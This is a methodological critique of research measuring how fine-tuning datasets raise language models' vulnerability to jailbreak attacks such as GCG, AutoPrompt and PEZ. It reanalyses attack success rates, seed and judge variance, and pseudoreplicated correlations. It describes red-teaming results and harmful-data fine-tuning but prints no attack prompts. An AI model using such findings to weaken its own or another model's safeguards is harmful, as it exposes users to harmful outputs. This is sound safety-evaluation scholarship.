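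Fixing the seed doesn't remove all randomness from training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which runs diverged even with every seed fixed, partly because some computing routines don't give exactly the same result each time.

### Luck and error in testing

A model can also answer the same request differently from one test to the next. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, it picks the most probable one. Fraser and colleagues tested the same models five times at a temperature of 0.7 and found that results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One Llama model, asked for an insulting message about Asian students, rebuked the user in one test and wrote the message in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had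 no clear effect on the Mistral models.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single test misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, or about six out of 80. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the error in an overall rate should be smaller.

Pandey and colleagues reduced one kind of luck by allowing five attempts per attack. Repetition has a side effect, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

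1 − (1 − q)⁵.

Raising q from 2% to 3% raises this chance from 9.6% to 14.1%, so a difference of one percentage point becomes 4.5. Pandey and colleagues report that their ASRs were consistent across runs, which is some reassurance about luck in testing. But they report only one trained model per dataset, so nobody knows how much their results would change with another training seed.

Judge errors are a bigger problem than luck because they may depend on the dataset. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful prompts. Two of the datasets have extremely short answers. ARC has science questions answered with a single letter, and BoolQ has questions answered with "True" or "False". Models trained on them often answered harmful requests in the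 same way. One replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying evidence of a murder.

A one-letter answer helps nobody, but the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of them unsafe. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7% after training on ARC, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. If every answer is a useless letter, the true rate α in the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues is zero, and the measured rate is just the judge's false alarm rate, FPR. Very short training answers don't always inflate the result, since the measured rate for Qwen3-4B was only 5.2% after training on BoolQ.

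A correlation between response length and these rates would partly reflect how Llama Guard handles single letters. The six-dataset study is unlikely to have such an extreme problem, since responses in all its datasets average dozens of tokens or more. It could have a milder one, because models trained on long, detailed responses may give longer answers, and a judge may be more likely to rate a long answer as harmful than a short one with the same content. Checking some of the answers with a second judge would show how serious this is. When Cao and colleagues did this with their LoRA models, the two judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers, which suggests that judge error is small when models write ordinary prose.

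Two sensible judges can show changes in opposite directions because they measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a judge that measures whether the model complied, while Llama Guard classifies whether the answer is unsafe. As they trained a small Llama model on Alpaca for longer, compliance rose overall while harmfulness fell. The direction of change also depended on the choice of requests. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another.

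### The six-dataset study in requests

Each request is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the published percentages convert to the numbers of successful attacks below. The last column shows how many of 400 plainly asked HarmBench requests each model answered harmfully.

| Training data | GCG (of 80) | AutoPrompt (of 80) | PEZ (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Plain requests (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
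| None (original model) | 11 | 17 | 17 | 45 | 68 |
| Engineering | 12 | 19 | 17 | 48 | 68 |
| Alpaca | 13 | 19 | 17 | 49 | 70 |
| Legal | 15 | 19 | 18 | 52 | 70 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | 19 | 18 | 52 | 71 |
| LAT Harmful | 28 | 40 | 34 | 102 | 228 |
| CB Harmful | 45 | 56 | 47 | 148 | 249 |

Training on each of the four harmless datasets added three to seven successes in 240 trials, and at most three in 400 plain requests (0.75 percentage points). The most and least damaging of the four differ by four successes. Pandey and colleagues report increased vulnerability in the models trained on legal and cybersecurity data, but a few borderline requests would be enough to produce or remove that increase.

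In the AutoPrompt column, the attack succeeded on 19 requests for each of the four models trained on harmless data, two more than for the original model. The success rates by type of request show that these were not the same 19. The attack succeeded on four of the 12 requests about drugs and chemicals for the model trained on Alpaca, but on only one for the model trained on cybersecurity data. Compared with its results on the original model, the attack must have gained at least four successes and lost at least two on each of the four models. Since AutoPrompt searches for a new attack text for every model, some of these changes may come from the search rather than the training.

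These small differences matter because rank correlation ignores their size. Four of the six datasets ranked in the study are harmless, so their order affects every correlation, even though their totals are 48, 49, 52 and 52. When the same four models were tested on 280 ready-made jailbreak prompts, 41 prompts succeeded against the engineering model, 42 against cybersecurity, and 43 each against Alpaca and legal, compared with 42 against the original model. Engineering is consistently lowest, but the order of the others changes with the test.

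### When training stops

Stopping every run at a loss of 1.3 doesn't equalise the amount of training, because some datasets are more predictable to the model than others. A dataset that starts at a loss of 1.4 may need only a few steps, while one that starts at 2.5 may need hundreds. Pandey and colleagues don't state how many steps each run took.

If every model makes the same number of passes over its data, the number of training steps can differ widely. At a batch size of 2, one pass takes 250 steps on the legal data and 26,001 on Alpaca. Fraser and colleagues warn that nobody can then tell whether the content of the data or the number of steps made the difference. Fixing the number of steps instead makes the passes unequal. After 500 steps, a model has seen the legal data twice but less than 2% of Alpaca. No choice is neutral, so a careful study would report the number of steps and check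 whether its ranking holds under another rule for training length.

The stopping rule could even create a correlation between a feature of the text and the ASR. If some vocabulary makes responses harder to predict, datasets that contain it would need more steps to reach a loss of 1.3, and more steps might weaken refusals. Vocabulary would then correlate with the ASR only because of the rule, and the correlation could vanish if every run had the same number of steps.

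Pandey and colleagues also trained on each dataset for 500 steps and tested the models every 50 steps with an embedding attack, which changes the numbers that represent a prompt instead of its words. Some of the resulting ASRs were:

| Steps | Engineering | Alpaca | Legal | Cybersecurity | LAT Harmful | CB Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
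| 100 | 62.5% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 60.0% | 67.5% | 71.3% |
| 300 | 63.8% | 67.5% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 71.3% | 66.3% |
| 500 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 57.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 68.8% |

The legal dataset ties for first after 300 steps and comes last after 500. Averaged over all ten tests, the two harmful datasets lead at 69.3% and 69.8%, while the other four lie between 60.9% and 65.8%, but a single test at an arbitrary step would often have missed this lead. The lead is much smaller than with the other attacks, partly because this attack already succeeds against the original model most of the time.

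Other results also depend on when training stops. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level over five passes through the training data. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that most of their models became less safe in the first one or two passes and then recovered.

### Two results for Alpaca

Cao and colleagues and the six-dataset study both trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Alpaca with LoRA at rank 16, but got very different results.

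| | Six-dataset study | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 2 | 8 |
| Stopping rule | Loss of 1.3 | 200 steps |
| Plain requests | 400 from HarmBench | 288 from HarmBench and AdvBench |
| Judge | HarmBench's classifier | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Harmful compliance before training | 17.0% | 0.7% |
| Harmful compliance after training | 17.5% | 34.4% to 59.0% |

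The gap between 17.0% and 0.7% existed before fine-tuning, so it must come from the requests, the judge or the way answers were generated. None of these easily explains why Alpaca added half a point in one study and 34 to 58 points in the other. The training recipe is a more likely reason. Cao and colleagues used four times the learning rate of the six-dataset study, and if Alpaca's loss was already near 1.3, that study's run would have ended almost immediately. Nobody has tested this by running both recipes with the same requests and judge.

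If the explanation is right, the six-dataset study trained its models on harmless data too lightly to show how much such data can weaken safety. Alpaca's near-zero effect would then be specific to those training settings, and a company that trained for longer or with larger steps could not rely on it. The ranking of the harmless datasets would be even less useful to such a company.

### What chance cannot explain

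The two harmful datasets had much larger effects. LAT Harmful added 57 attack successes in 240 trials and CB Harmful added 103, compared with at most seven for any harmless dataset. On plain requests, they raised harmful compliance by 40 and 45 points. LAT Harmful's 23.7-point rise in average ASR is slightly smaller than the widest gap between seeds in Cao and colleagues' grid, so a single run with a single attack might have left some doubt. But the increase appeared with all three main attacks, with plain requests, with ready-made jailbreaks, and in separately trained Qwen and Falcon models. An unusual seed would not produce the increase in all of these cases. Incoherent answers are not a good explanation either, since these models did nearly as well as the original on tests of general ability.

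Differences in training length might account for part of the gap, but probably not for most of it. The harmful data moved the weights further even over the same number of steps. Between steps 50 and 500, the overall size of the LoRA matrices grew by 0.7 for LAT Harmful and 1.0 for CB Harmful, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the other four. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further tended to be less safe, so this movement may be one way the data reduce safety as well as a rival explanation.

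The order of the two harmful datasets also looks reliable, because CB Harmful did more damage than LAT Harmful with each of the three main attacks and in all three starting models. The evidence thus supports a ranking with three levels, with the four harmless datasets lowest, LAT Harmful next and CB Harmful highest.

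## How many independent observations six datasets provide

A reliable ranking of datasets by how much they weaken safety is evidence about a feature such as response length or toxicity only if it matches that feature more closely than it would match an irrelevant one by chance. How surprising a match is depends on the number of independent observations behind it, which depends on the claim being tested.

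| Claim | One observation | Number in the six-dataset study |
|---|---|---|
| This model, trained on CB Harmful, is more vulnerable than the original | A test request | 80 |
| Training Llama 3.1 on CB Harmful makes it more vulnerable | A training run on CB Harmful | 1 |
| Datasets with longer responses make Llama 3.1 more vulnerable | A dataset | 6 |

The correlations concern the last claim. Testing more requests or adding attacks measures each model better, but there are still only six datasets.

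### Eighteen rates from six datasets

Pandey and colleagues write that they correlated the mean of each feature with the average attack success rate (ASR), which would give six pairs of numbers. Their p-values imply 18. The usual test converts a correlation ρ from n observations into

t = ρ · √(n − 2) / √(1 − ρ²).

For response length, ρ is 0.714. With 18 observations, t is 0.714 × √16 / √(1 − 0.714²) ≈ 4.08, which gives the published p-value of about 0.0009. With 17 observations, p would be 0.0013, and with 19 it would be 0.0006. With six, t would be 2.04 and p about 0.11.

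The figure of eighteen comes from multiplying six datasets by three attacks. Entering each dataset three times, once with each attack's success rate, reproduces all thirteen published correlations to the last digit, but only if the PEZ attack succeeded against the engineering model 22.5% of the time rather than the printed 21.3%, a difference of one request. This is an inference from the printed numbers, but it is hard to see how else they could fit so well.

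### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, a term from *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984). In an example from the paper, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre in a lake than at ten, and puts eight bags of leaves at one spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets of bags shows that the two spots differ, but not that rotting depends on depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert found errors of this kind in 48 of 101 ecological field experiments that used statistical tests.

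More measurements make the problem worse. Hurlbert imagines a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. One half of a field happens to have 52 beetles per square metre and the other 50, and the researcher sprays only one half. With ten samples from each half, a test at the 5% level finds a "significant effect" 9% of the time. This rises to 42% with 100 samples from each half and 88% with 300. If the researcher instead sprays small plots chosen at random across the field, the rate stays at 5% regardless of the number of plots.

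The six-dataset study has one row for each combination of dataset and attack, but using more attacks doesn't add independent observations of a dataset's features. CB Harmful, for example, has the same mean response length whichever attack a researcher uses, so its three rows repeat one value. If Pandey and colleagues had used ten attacks and found the same correlation of 0.714 across the 60 rows, the test would have given a p-value below one in a billion, even though the data still came from six datasets.

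Assigning a feature's six values to the datasets in every possible order, while keeping the 18 success rates fixed, shows how often the 18-row test gives a false positive. The test gives p < 0.05 in 168 of the 720 orders, or 23%. At that rate, about three of thirteen features unrelated to vulnerability would look significant on average, compared with fewer than one if the false-positive rate were the intended 5%.

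Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that worries like Hurlbert's come from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence. Whether or not he is right about ecology, a false alarm rate of 23% is a real problem for a test that is meant to have a rate of 5%.

Hurlbert accepts that an experiment with one unit per treatment can be valid if the units are identical beforehand and only the treatment makes them differ afterwards. Copies of a language model trained with the same recipe meet this condition, apart from randomness in training, whereas two ponds never do. The six-dataset study is therefore in a better position than most field ecology to show that CB Harmful as a whole does damage. It has no such advantage in showing the effect of response length, because the datasets were never identical.

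### The same correlations with six observations

Legal and cybersecurity have the same average ASR, so they share ranks 3 and 4 and each gets 3.5. Because of this tie, the short formula for the Spearman correlation doesn't apply exactly. The general method is to take each rank's distance from the mean rank of 3.5 and multiply the two distances for each dataset.

| Dataset | Rank by response length | Average ASR | Rank by ASR | Product of distances |
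|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1 | 21.7% | 3.5 | 0 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 20.4% | 2 | 2.25 |
| Engineering | 3 | 20.0% | 1 | 1.25 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 21.7% | 3.5 | 0 |
| LAT Harmful | 5 | 42.5% | 5 | 2.25 |
| CB Harmful | 6 | 61.7% | 6 | 6.25 |

The products add up to 12. The squared distances add up to 17.5 for length and 17 for ASR, so

ρ = 12 / √(17.5 × 17) ≈ 0.70.

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which counts orders as in the earlier example with four datasets. Of the 720 possible orders of the length ranks, 50 give a ρ at least as high as the observed value, and another 50 give a ρ at least as far below zero. The p-value is therefore 100/720, or about 0.14, so a meaningless feature would correlate with the ASRs at least this strongly, in either direction, about one time in seven.

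The table below does the same for all six features that Pandey and colleagues report as significant. The last column instead uses all 18 success rates, as the published analysis apparently did, but the test moves each dataset's three rows together when it shuffles the feature values.

| Feature | Published ρ | Published p | ρ from six averages | Exact p from six averages | Exact p from 18 rates, shuffled by dataset |
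|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.714 | 0.0009 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Response type-token ratio (TTR) | −0.714 | 0.0009 | −0.70 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Prompt toxicity | 0.708 | 0.0010 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Response toxicity | 0.701 | 0.0012 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.664 | 0.0027 | −0.58 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Prompt TTR | 0.613 | 0.0068 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Pandey and colleagues say they used the averages, and with those, none of the six features has a p-value below 0.05. If the engineering figure of 22.5% is correct, engineering ties with Alpaca, and the four strongest correlations all become 0.74 in absolute value, each with a p-value of 0.12.

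The 18-rate version supports the study's findings more strongly, with p-values just below 0.05 for four features. It gives more weight to the wide gap between the harmful and harmless datasets, which ranking the averages discards. Both versions are legitimate, so a result that depends on which one is used is weak evidence unless the researcher chose the version in advance. Even the 18-rate version gives p-values about 20 to 40 times the published ones.

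### Thirteen features

Each of these p-values is for a single feature. Testing thirteen independent, irrelevant features at the 5% level with a correct test gives a 1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For thirteen features, the threshold becomes 0.05/13, or about 0.0038.

No feature could have passed it, because the smallest possible p-value is 4/720, or about 0.0056. Six datasets can be ordered in 720 ways. Legal and cybersecurity are tied, so swapping their feature values never changes the correlation. Two orders therefore give the best possible match, and two more give the best possible mismatch. Five of the six published p-values are smaller than 4/720.

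The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when features overlap, as some of these do. Response length and response TTR rank the six datasets in exactly opposite orders, so the second test repeats the first. The same is true of cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. Counting each pair as one test leaves eleven tests and raises the threshold to 0.0045, which the results still do not meet.

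### How large the correlation might be

A confidence interval for a correlation usually starts from a transformation that makes its errors roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), with a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3).

For response length, this gives a 95% interval of about −0.27 to 0.96 with six datasets. The approximation is crude for so few ranks, but the data are clearly compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation, through almost no correlation, to a very strong positive one. With 18 independent observations, the interval around the published correlation of 0.714 would be 0.37 to 0.89.

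With only six datasets, a correct test would also miss most real relations. If the true correlation were 0.7, the test would give p < 0.05 only about three times in ten. So neither the recalculated p-values for response length nor the high p-value for a feature such as prompt readability is evidence that these features are irrelevant.

A correlation that reaches significance is probably an overestimate. Given the tie, a correlation between a feature and the six averages must be at least 0.84 in size for p to fall below 0.05. If the true value is 0.5, a researcher will either find no significant correlation or report one that is far too high.

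A study of a single feature would need about 14 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7. A study of thirteen features would need about 23 with the Bonferroni threshold. A university group could study that many, since fine-tuning with LoRA is cheap and public collections contain thousands of datasets.

### More models and more seeds

Pandey and colleagues also trained Qwen and Falcon models, and a larger study could add a dozen more starting models with several random seeds for each. This would be worth doing because both the seed and the model can change the ranking of harmless datasets, but the study would still have only six datasets.

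A simple model of the ASR shows why. For dataset j, starting model k and training run s, let

ASR = μₖ + β · xⱼ + uⱼ + wⱼₖ + eⱼₖₛ.

Here μₖ is the typical ASR for the starting model, xⱼ is the feature, for instance mean response length, and β is its effect. The term uⱼ stands for everything else about the dataset that matters on every model, wⱼₖ for whatever matters only when this dataset meets this model, and eⱼₖₛ for luck in training and testing. If every one of K models trains on every dataset S times, and u is unrelated to x, the variance of the estimated β is

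(σᵤ² + σ_w²/K + σₑ²/(KS)) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)².

Adding models and seeds shrinks the second and third terms of the numerator but does not reduce σᵤ², because every model is fine-tuned on the same six datasets, with the same peculiarities.

Suppose σᵤ is 10 percentage points and the other two standard deviations are 5 points each. Training 20 models three times on each of the six datasets, instead of one model once, increases the number of runs from 6 to 360 and reduces the standard error of β by 18%. Training one model once on each of twelve datasets, with a similar spread of response lengths, takes 12 runs and reduces the standard error by 29%.

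The same limit applies to experiments with many more models. Cao and colleagues trained 138 models but used five datasets. Five datasets can be ranked in only 120 orders, so no rank correlation between a dataset feature and harmful compliance could have a p-value below 2/120, or about 0.017, however many models they trained. They did not use their models to look for such correlations, and having so many models is useful for studying the effects of seeds and starting models.

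### Datasets as a sample

Psychologists had a similar argument about the words and pictures they use in experiments. If 50 people respond faster to the nouns on a list than to the verbs, a standard analysis tests whether new people would do the same, but not whether new nouns and verbs would give the same result. The experimenter, however, wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A factor is fixed if the conclusions concern only the items used, and random if those items represent a larger population.

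*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) found that the problem was still widespread almost forty years later. In tests of implicit attitudes, for example, researchers show participants photographs of Black and white people, then draw conclusions about attitudes to Black and white people in general. Wolsiefer explains that if the researchers ignore the variation between photographs, their results apply to new participants only when the photographs are exactly the same. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that ignored one source of variation produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended in extreme cases.

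Judd and colleagues recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation between participants and between stimuli at the same time. The equation above becomes a mixed model if uⱼ is treated as a random draw for each dataset. A mixed model would correct the p-value by not counting the three attacks as three datasets, but it cannot make up for having only six datasets, which provide very little information for estimating σᵤ.

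A claim about response length is useful only for datasets that nobody has tested yet, so anyone making it has to treat the six tested datasets as a sample, even though Pandey and colleagues picked them deliberately and did not draw them from any population. The datasets could be treated as fixed if the conclusions were only about these six. Someone deciding whether to train on LAT Harmful or the legal data, for example, can compare their ASRs in the table and needs no correlation.

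Choosing the datasets deliberately makes that harder to justify. Nobody has a list of all fine-tuning datasets to sample from at random, and few companies would train on either of the two harmful ones. Even the exact p-values therefore measure only how often an arbitrary feature would match these particular ASRs as well as the real one did, and shouldn't be read as error rates for datasets in general.

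### What an exploratory screen can accept

Exploratory work like the six-dataset study can reasonably accept more false alarms than confirmatory work, because a later experiment can expose a false alarm but nobody will follow up a discarded feature. An exploratory screen might therefore keep every feature with an exact p-value below 0.2. Based on the six averages, it would keep four of the thirteen features: response toxicity, prompt toxicity, response length and response TTR. Two or three could pass by luck even if none of the thirteen mattered, which is tolerable if someone will test all four.

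A screen on those terms does not need a p-value of 0.0009. Hurlbert also accepts that experiments without replication are sometimes the only or best option, but objects when statistical tests give their tentative conclusions "an unmerited veneer of rigor". Twenty years later, in a reply to critics, Hurlbert added that some experiments without replicated treatments do allow valid tests. The permutation test is a valid test of whether a feature matches these six ASRs better than chance, and it provides much weaker evidence than the p-value of 0.0009 suggests.

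Calling the work exploratory also means that its correlations need testing before anyone acts on them. A company that used them to filter its data would skip the experiment meant to catch false positives. The six datasets can't provide that test, because a feature selected for matching their ASRs will match them again in any reanalysis. A fair test needs datasets that weren't used in the selection, and a prediction of how their ASRs will rank, made before anyone trains a model on them.

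## Whether text features can be separated from harmful content and from each other

Even a correlation too strong to be a coincidence would not show what weakens the model. If the cause is the compliant answers in LAT Harmful and CB Harmful, any text property that distinguishes these two datasets from the others will correlate with the attack success rate (ASR), even if it has no effect of its own. Some researchers already treat such properties as causes. Wang and colleagues, for instance, cite the six-dataset study for the view that "specific content features" can override safety alignment.

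### Where the two harmful datasets rank

The table shows where the two harmful datasets rank among the six on each feature, from 1 (lowest mean) to 6 (highest), using the means that Pandey and colleagues published. Bold marks the features they report as significant. TTR is the type-token ratio.

| Feature | LAT Harmful | CB Harmful | Published correlation with ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Response length** | 5 | 6 | 0.714 |
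| **Prompt toxicity** | 5 | 6 | 0.708 |
| **Response toxicity** | 5 | 6 | 0.701 |
| **Prompt TTR** | 6 | 5 | 0.613 |
| **Prompt sentiment** | 1 | 2 | −0.664 |
| **Response TTR** | 2 | 1 | −0.714 |
| KL divergence | 3 | 2 | −0.414 |
| Response readability | 1 | 3 | −0.401 |
| Prompt readability | 3 | 2 | −0.303 |
| Prompt length | 2 | 3 | −0.246 |
| Cosine similarity | 3 | 4 | 0.038 |
| Euclidean distance | 4 | 3 | −0.038 |
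| Response sentiment | 4 | 3 | −0.038 |

The six significant features are exactly those on which the two harmful datasets hold the two highest or the two lowest ranks. Two datasets can occupy 15 different pairs of ranks, and two of those pairs (1 with 2, and 5 with 6) lie at an end, so a random ordering puts the harmful datasets together at one end with probability 2/15, or about 13%. If all 13 features were unrelated to harmfulness, an average of 1.7 would show this pattern. Six is far more than that, so the text of the harmful datasets is unusual.

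The position of these two datasets also nearly fixes the correlation. In the 18-row analysis that reproduces the published figures, any feature with both harmful datasets at one end has an absolute correlation between 0.613 and 0.752, whatever the order of the four harmless ones. Prompt TTR is at the bottom of that range, and its published p-value is still 0.0068. Any such feature would therefore have been significant, so the test in effect measured whether a feature separates harmful datasets from harmless ones.

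### Compliant answers as a common cause

The causal diagram drawn earlier for the invented dataset D produces this pattern once it includes the other features:

attack success rate ← compliant answers to harmful requests → long responses → repetitive vocabulary

A further arrow runs from the harmful requests and answers to toxicity and negative sentiment.

The way researchers built the two datasets supports the arrows to the text features. LAT Harmful comes from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). One language model wrote harmful requests, the researchers kept those of intermediate length, and a second model, trained to be helpful, answered them. For CB Harmful, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) used an uncensored model to write "short harmful queries" and their answers. Prompts in both datasets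 are therefore short, averaging 15 and 17 tokens, compared with 30 to 48 in the engineering, legal and cybersecurity data. Short prompts tend to repeat fewer words, which helps explain their high TTR.

The arrow to the ASR has experimental support. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples and varied how many were harmful, filling the rest with school mathematics. As the harmful share rose from 0% to 10%, 30% and 50%, the model's harmful score rose from 2.2 to 16.2, 57.3 and 71.3. But replacing mathematics problems with harmful requests also changes the data's toxicity, sentiment and probably length, so this experiment alone can't show that compliance caused the increase.

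A better contrast keeps the prompts the same and changes the answers. The researchers who built LAT Harmful also had a model write refusals to the same requests. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct towards the refusals and away from the harmful answers, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9% and AutoPrompt's from 15.1% to 1.0%. In the six-dataset study, training on the compliant answers more than doubled both attacks' success rates. However, the refusal training had conditions that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, such as a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on everyday conversations. It also didn't reduce the success of every attack. Five of the six became less successful, but the other rose from 8.9% to 14.3%.

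*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to the same conclusion. It gave two models safety training on the hardest prompts in an adversarial set. Attack success rates fell well below those of the original models, but the trained models also refused more harmless requests.

Prompt toxicity, prompt sentiment and prompt TTR depend only on the prompts, so they are the same whether compliant answers or refusals follow. Therefore, none of the three can be sufficient to weaken a model's safety. This argument does not apply to the two response features, length and TTR, because refusals probably differ from compliant answers in both.

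### The four datasets that remain

Excluding the two harmful datasets removes the confounder but also nearly all the variation in the outcome, since the ASRs for the remaining four datasets range from 20.0% to 21.7%.

The difference between the harmful and harmless groups accounts for 87% of the variance in the six average ASRs. The difference between LAT Harmful and CB Harmful accounts for another 12%, and differences among the four harmless datasets account for 0.2%.

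| Feature | Range of means, harmless datasets | LAT Harmful | CB Harmful | Correlation with ASR, harmless datasets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 45.5 to 105 | 123 | 374 | −0.11 |
| Response TTR | 0.757 to 0.882 | 0.670 | 0.636 | 0.11 |
| Prompt toxicity | 0.0007 to 0.0062 | 0.0292 | 0.0328 | 0.11 |
| Response toxicity | 0.0007 to 0.0044 | 0.0162 | 0.0203 | 0.32 |
| Prompt sentiment | 0.010 to 0.060 | −0.058 | −0.015 | 0.32 |
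| Prompt TTR | 0.856 to 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.966 | −0.74 |

Among the four harmless datasets, only the two toxicity features correlate with ASR in the same direction as they do across all six datasets. The correlations for the other four features reverse. For example, harmless datasets with more varied prompts had lower ASRs, while the published correlation implies higher ones. These correlations are too uncertain to support the reverse claims, because with four datasets, two of them tied, even a perfect match would have a p-value of 0.17. But the four harmless datasets don't support the published claims about length, vocabulary and sentiment either.

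### Length and vocabulary

Features are collinear when they vary together so closely that nobody can estimate their separate effects. This problem is distinct from confounding and would remain even if all six datasets were harmless.

Response length and response TTR are partly collinear because TTR is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has five words, four of them different, so its TTR is 0.8. "The dog saw the cat and the cat saw the dog" has eleven words, five of them different, so its TTR is 0.45. A longer text usually has a lower TTR because common words recur, even if the author's vocabulary is just as rich.

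The opposite rankings of the two features come from these means:

| Dataset | Response length | Rank | Response TTR | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 45.5 | 1 | 0.882 | 6 |
| Alpaca | 56.4 | 2 | 0.848 | 5 |
| Engineering | 65.1 | 3 | 0.841 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | 105 | 4 | 0.757 | 3 |
| LAT Harmful | 123 | 5 | 0.670 | 2 |
| CB Harmful | 374 | 6 | 0.636 | 1 |

The rank correlation is −1, so the two published correlations with the ASR differ only in sign. Suppose someone tries to estimate both effects at once from the ranks, with L for the length rank and T for the TTR rank. Since T is always 7 − L,

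a + b·L + c·T = (a + 7c) + (b − c)·L.

The data determine only b − c, which is about 7.7 percentage points per rank, so any pair of values with that difference fits the six datasets equally well. If b = 7.7 and c = 0, only length matters. If b = 0 and c = −7.7, only vocabulary matters. If b = 10 and c = 2.3, varied vocabulary makes models more vulnerable.

Measuring TTR over a fixed number of words, such as the first 40 of each response, would remove its arithmetical link to response length. It might also change the ranking of the datasets. Responses in CB Harmful are three times as long as those in LAT Harmful but have almost the same TTR, so LAT Harmful may have the more repetitive vocabulary at equal length. Harmful content could still confound the new measure.

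### Variance inflation

The original values carry more information than ranks, and on those the two features are not perfectly collinear. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much collinearity costs. To calculate it for a feature, one predicts that feature from the other features in the model and notes the share of its variance that the prediction explains, R². Then

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²).

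The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much a feature's overlap with the other features multiplies the variance of its estimated slope. A VIF of 1 means no overlap.

Mean response length and type-token ratio (TTR) have an ordinary correlation of −0.82 across the six datasets. In a model with only these two predictors, the R² between them is about 0.66 and the variance inflation factor (VIF) is about 3. The standard error grows by the square root of the VIF, to 1.7 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. If length and TTR are replaced by their ranks, R² is 1 and the VIF is infinite. Prompt toxicity and response toxicity have a correlation of 0.97, which gives a VIF of about 18 and a standard error more than four times as large as it would be without the correlation.

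A model with all thirteen features has an infinite VIF for each of them, because any five unrelated features are enough to predict a sixth perfectly across six datasets. The same count shows why nobody can estimate thirteen effects from these data. The model

ASR = a + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₃x₁₃

has 14 unknown numbers, and six datasets supply six equations. An intercept and five slopes already reproduce all six ASRs exactly. There are 1,287 ways to choose five features from thirteen, and barring exact redundancies each choice fits perfectly and gives its own account of what weakens safety. Decision trees and neural networks have the same difficulty. A method that returns a single answer has to choose among the perfect fits by some rule of its own, and that rule isn't evidence about language models.

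### Adjusting for harmfulness

The usual remedy for a confounder is to hold it constant. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) does this for a different question, whether judges rate a model's longer answers as safer. Comparing refusals with compliant answers would mix length with harmfulness, so the researchers first looked at refusals alone. If anything, judges tended to rate longer refusals as more harmful, and the full sample showed the same direction. The researchers note that this is an association, since they did not manipulate length. Comparing answers within a group is workable there because each group contains many answers of different lengths.

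Each group in the six-dataset study contains four datasets or two. The equivalent adjustment is a regression with a label H, equal to 1 for the two harmful datasets and 0 for the others:

ASR = a + b·H + c·length.

Fitting this to the six average ASRs gives an effect of 7.2 percentage points per 100 extra tokens of response length. Standard software would report a p-value of about 0.006, so length still seems to matter after adjustment.

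That result comes almost entirely from one comparison. The estimate of c is a weighted average of the slopes within the two groups. Among the harmless datasets, the slope is 1.0 point per 100 tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. Between LAT Harmful and CB Harmful, it is 7.6 points. The harmful datasets get 94% of the weight because their mean lengths are so far apart. The p-value is small because the regression assumes that two harmful datasets with equally long answers would differ by no more than harmless ones do, about two points. Nothing supports that assumption. Different models wrote the two sets of answers, which may differ in accuracy, detail and willingness to help as well as in length.

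### Lack of overlap

Adjustment also requires overlap, meaning that some harmful and harmless datasets have similar values of the feature. To separate the effect of length from that of harmfulness, one has to compare long and short answers among the harmless ones or among the harmful ones. The harmless datasets have mean response lengths of up to 105 tokens, so any estimate of their effect at 374 tokens is a guess based on extending a line far beyond the data.

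The harmful and harmless datasets don't overlap on any of the six significant features, because each of these features puts both harmful datasets at one end of the ranking. On six of the other seven features, both harmful datasets lie within the range of the harmless ones. The exception is response readability, where LAT Harmful falls just outside that range. Adjusting for harmfulness is therefore feasible mainly for features that showed no strong relation to begin with.

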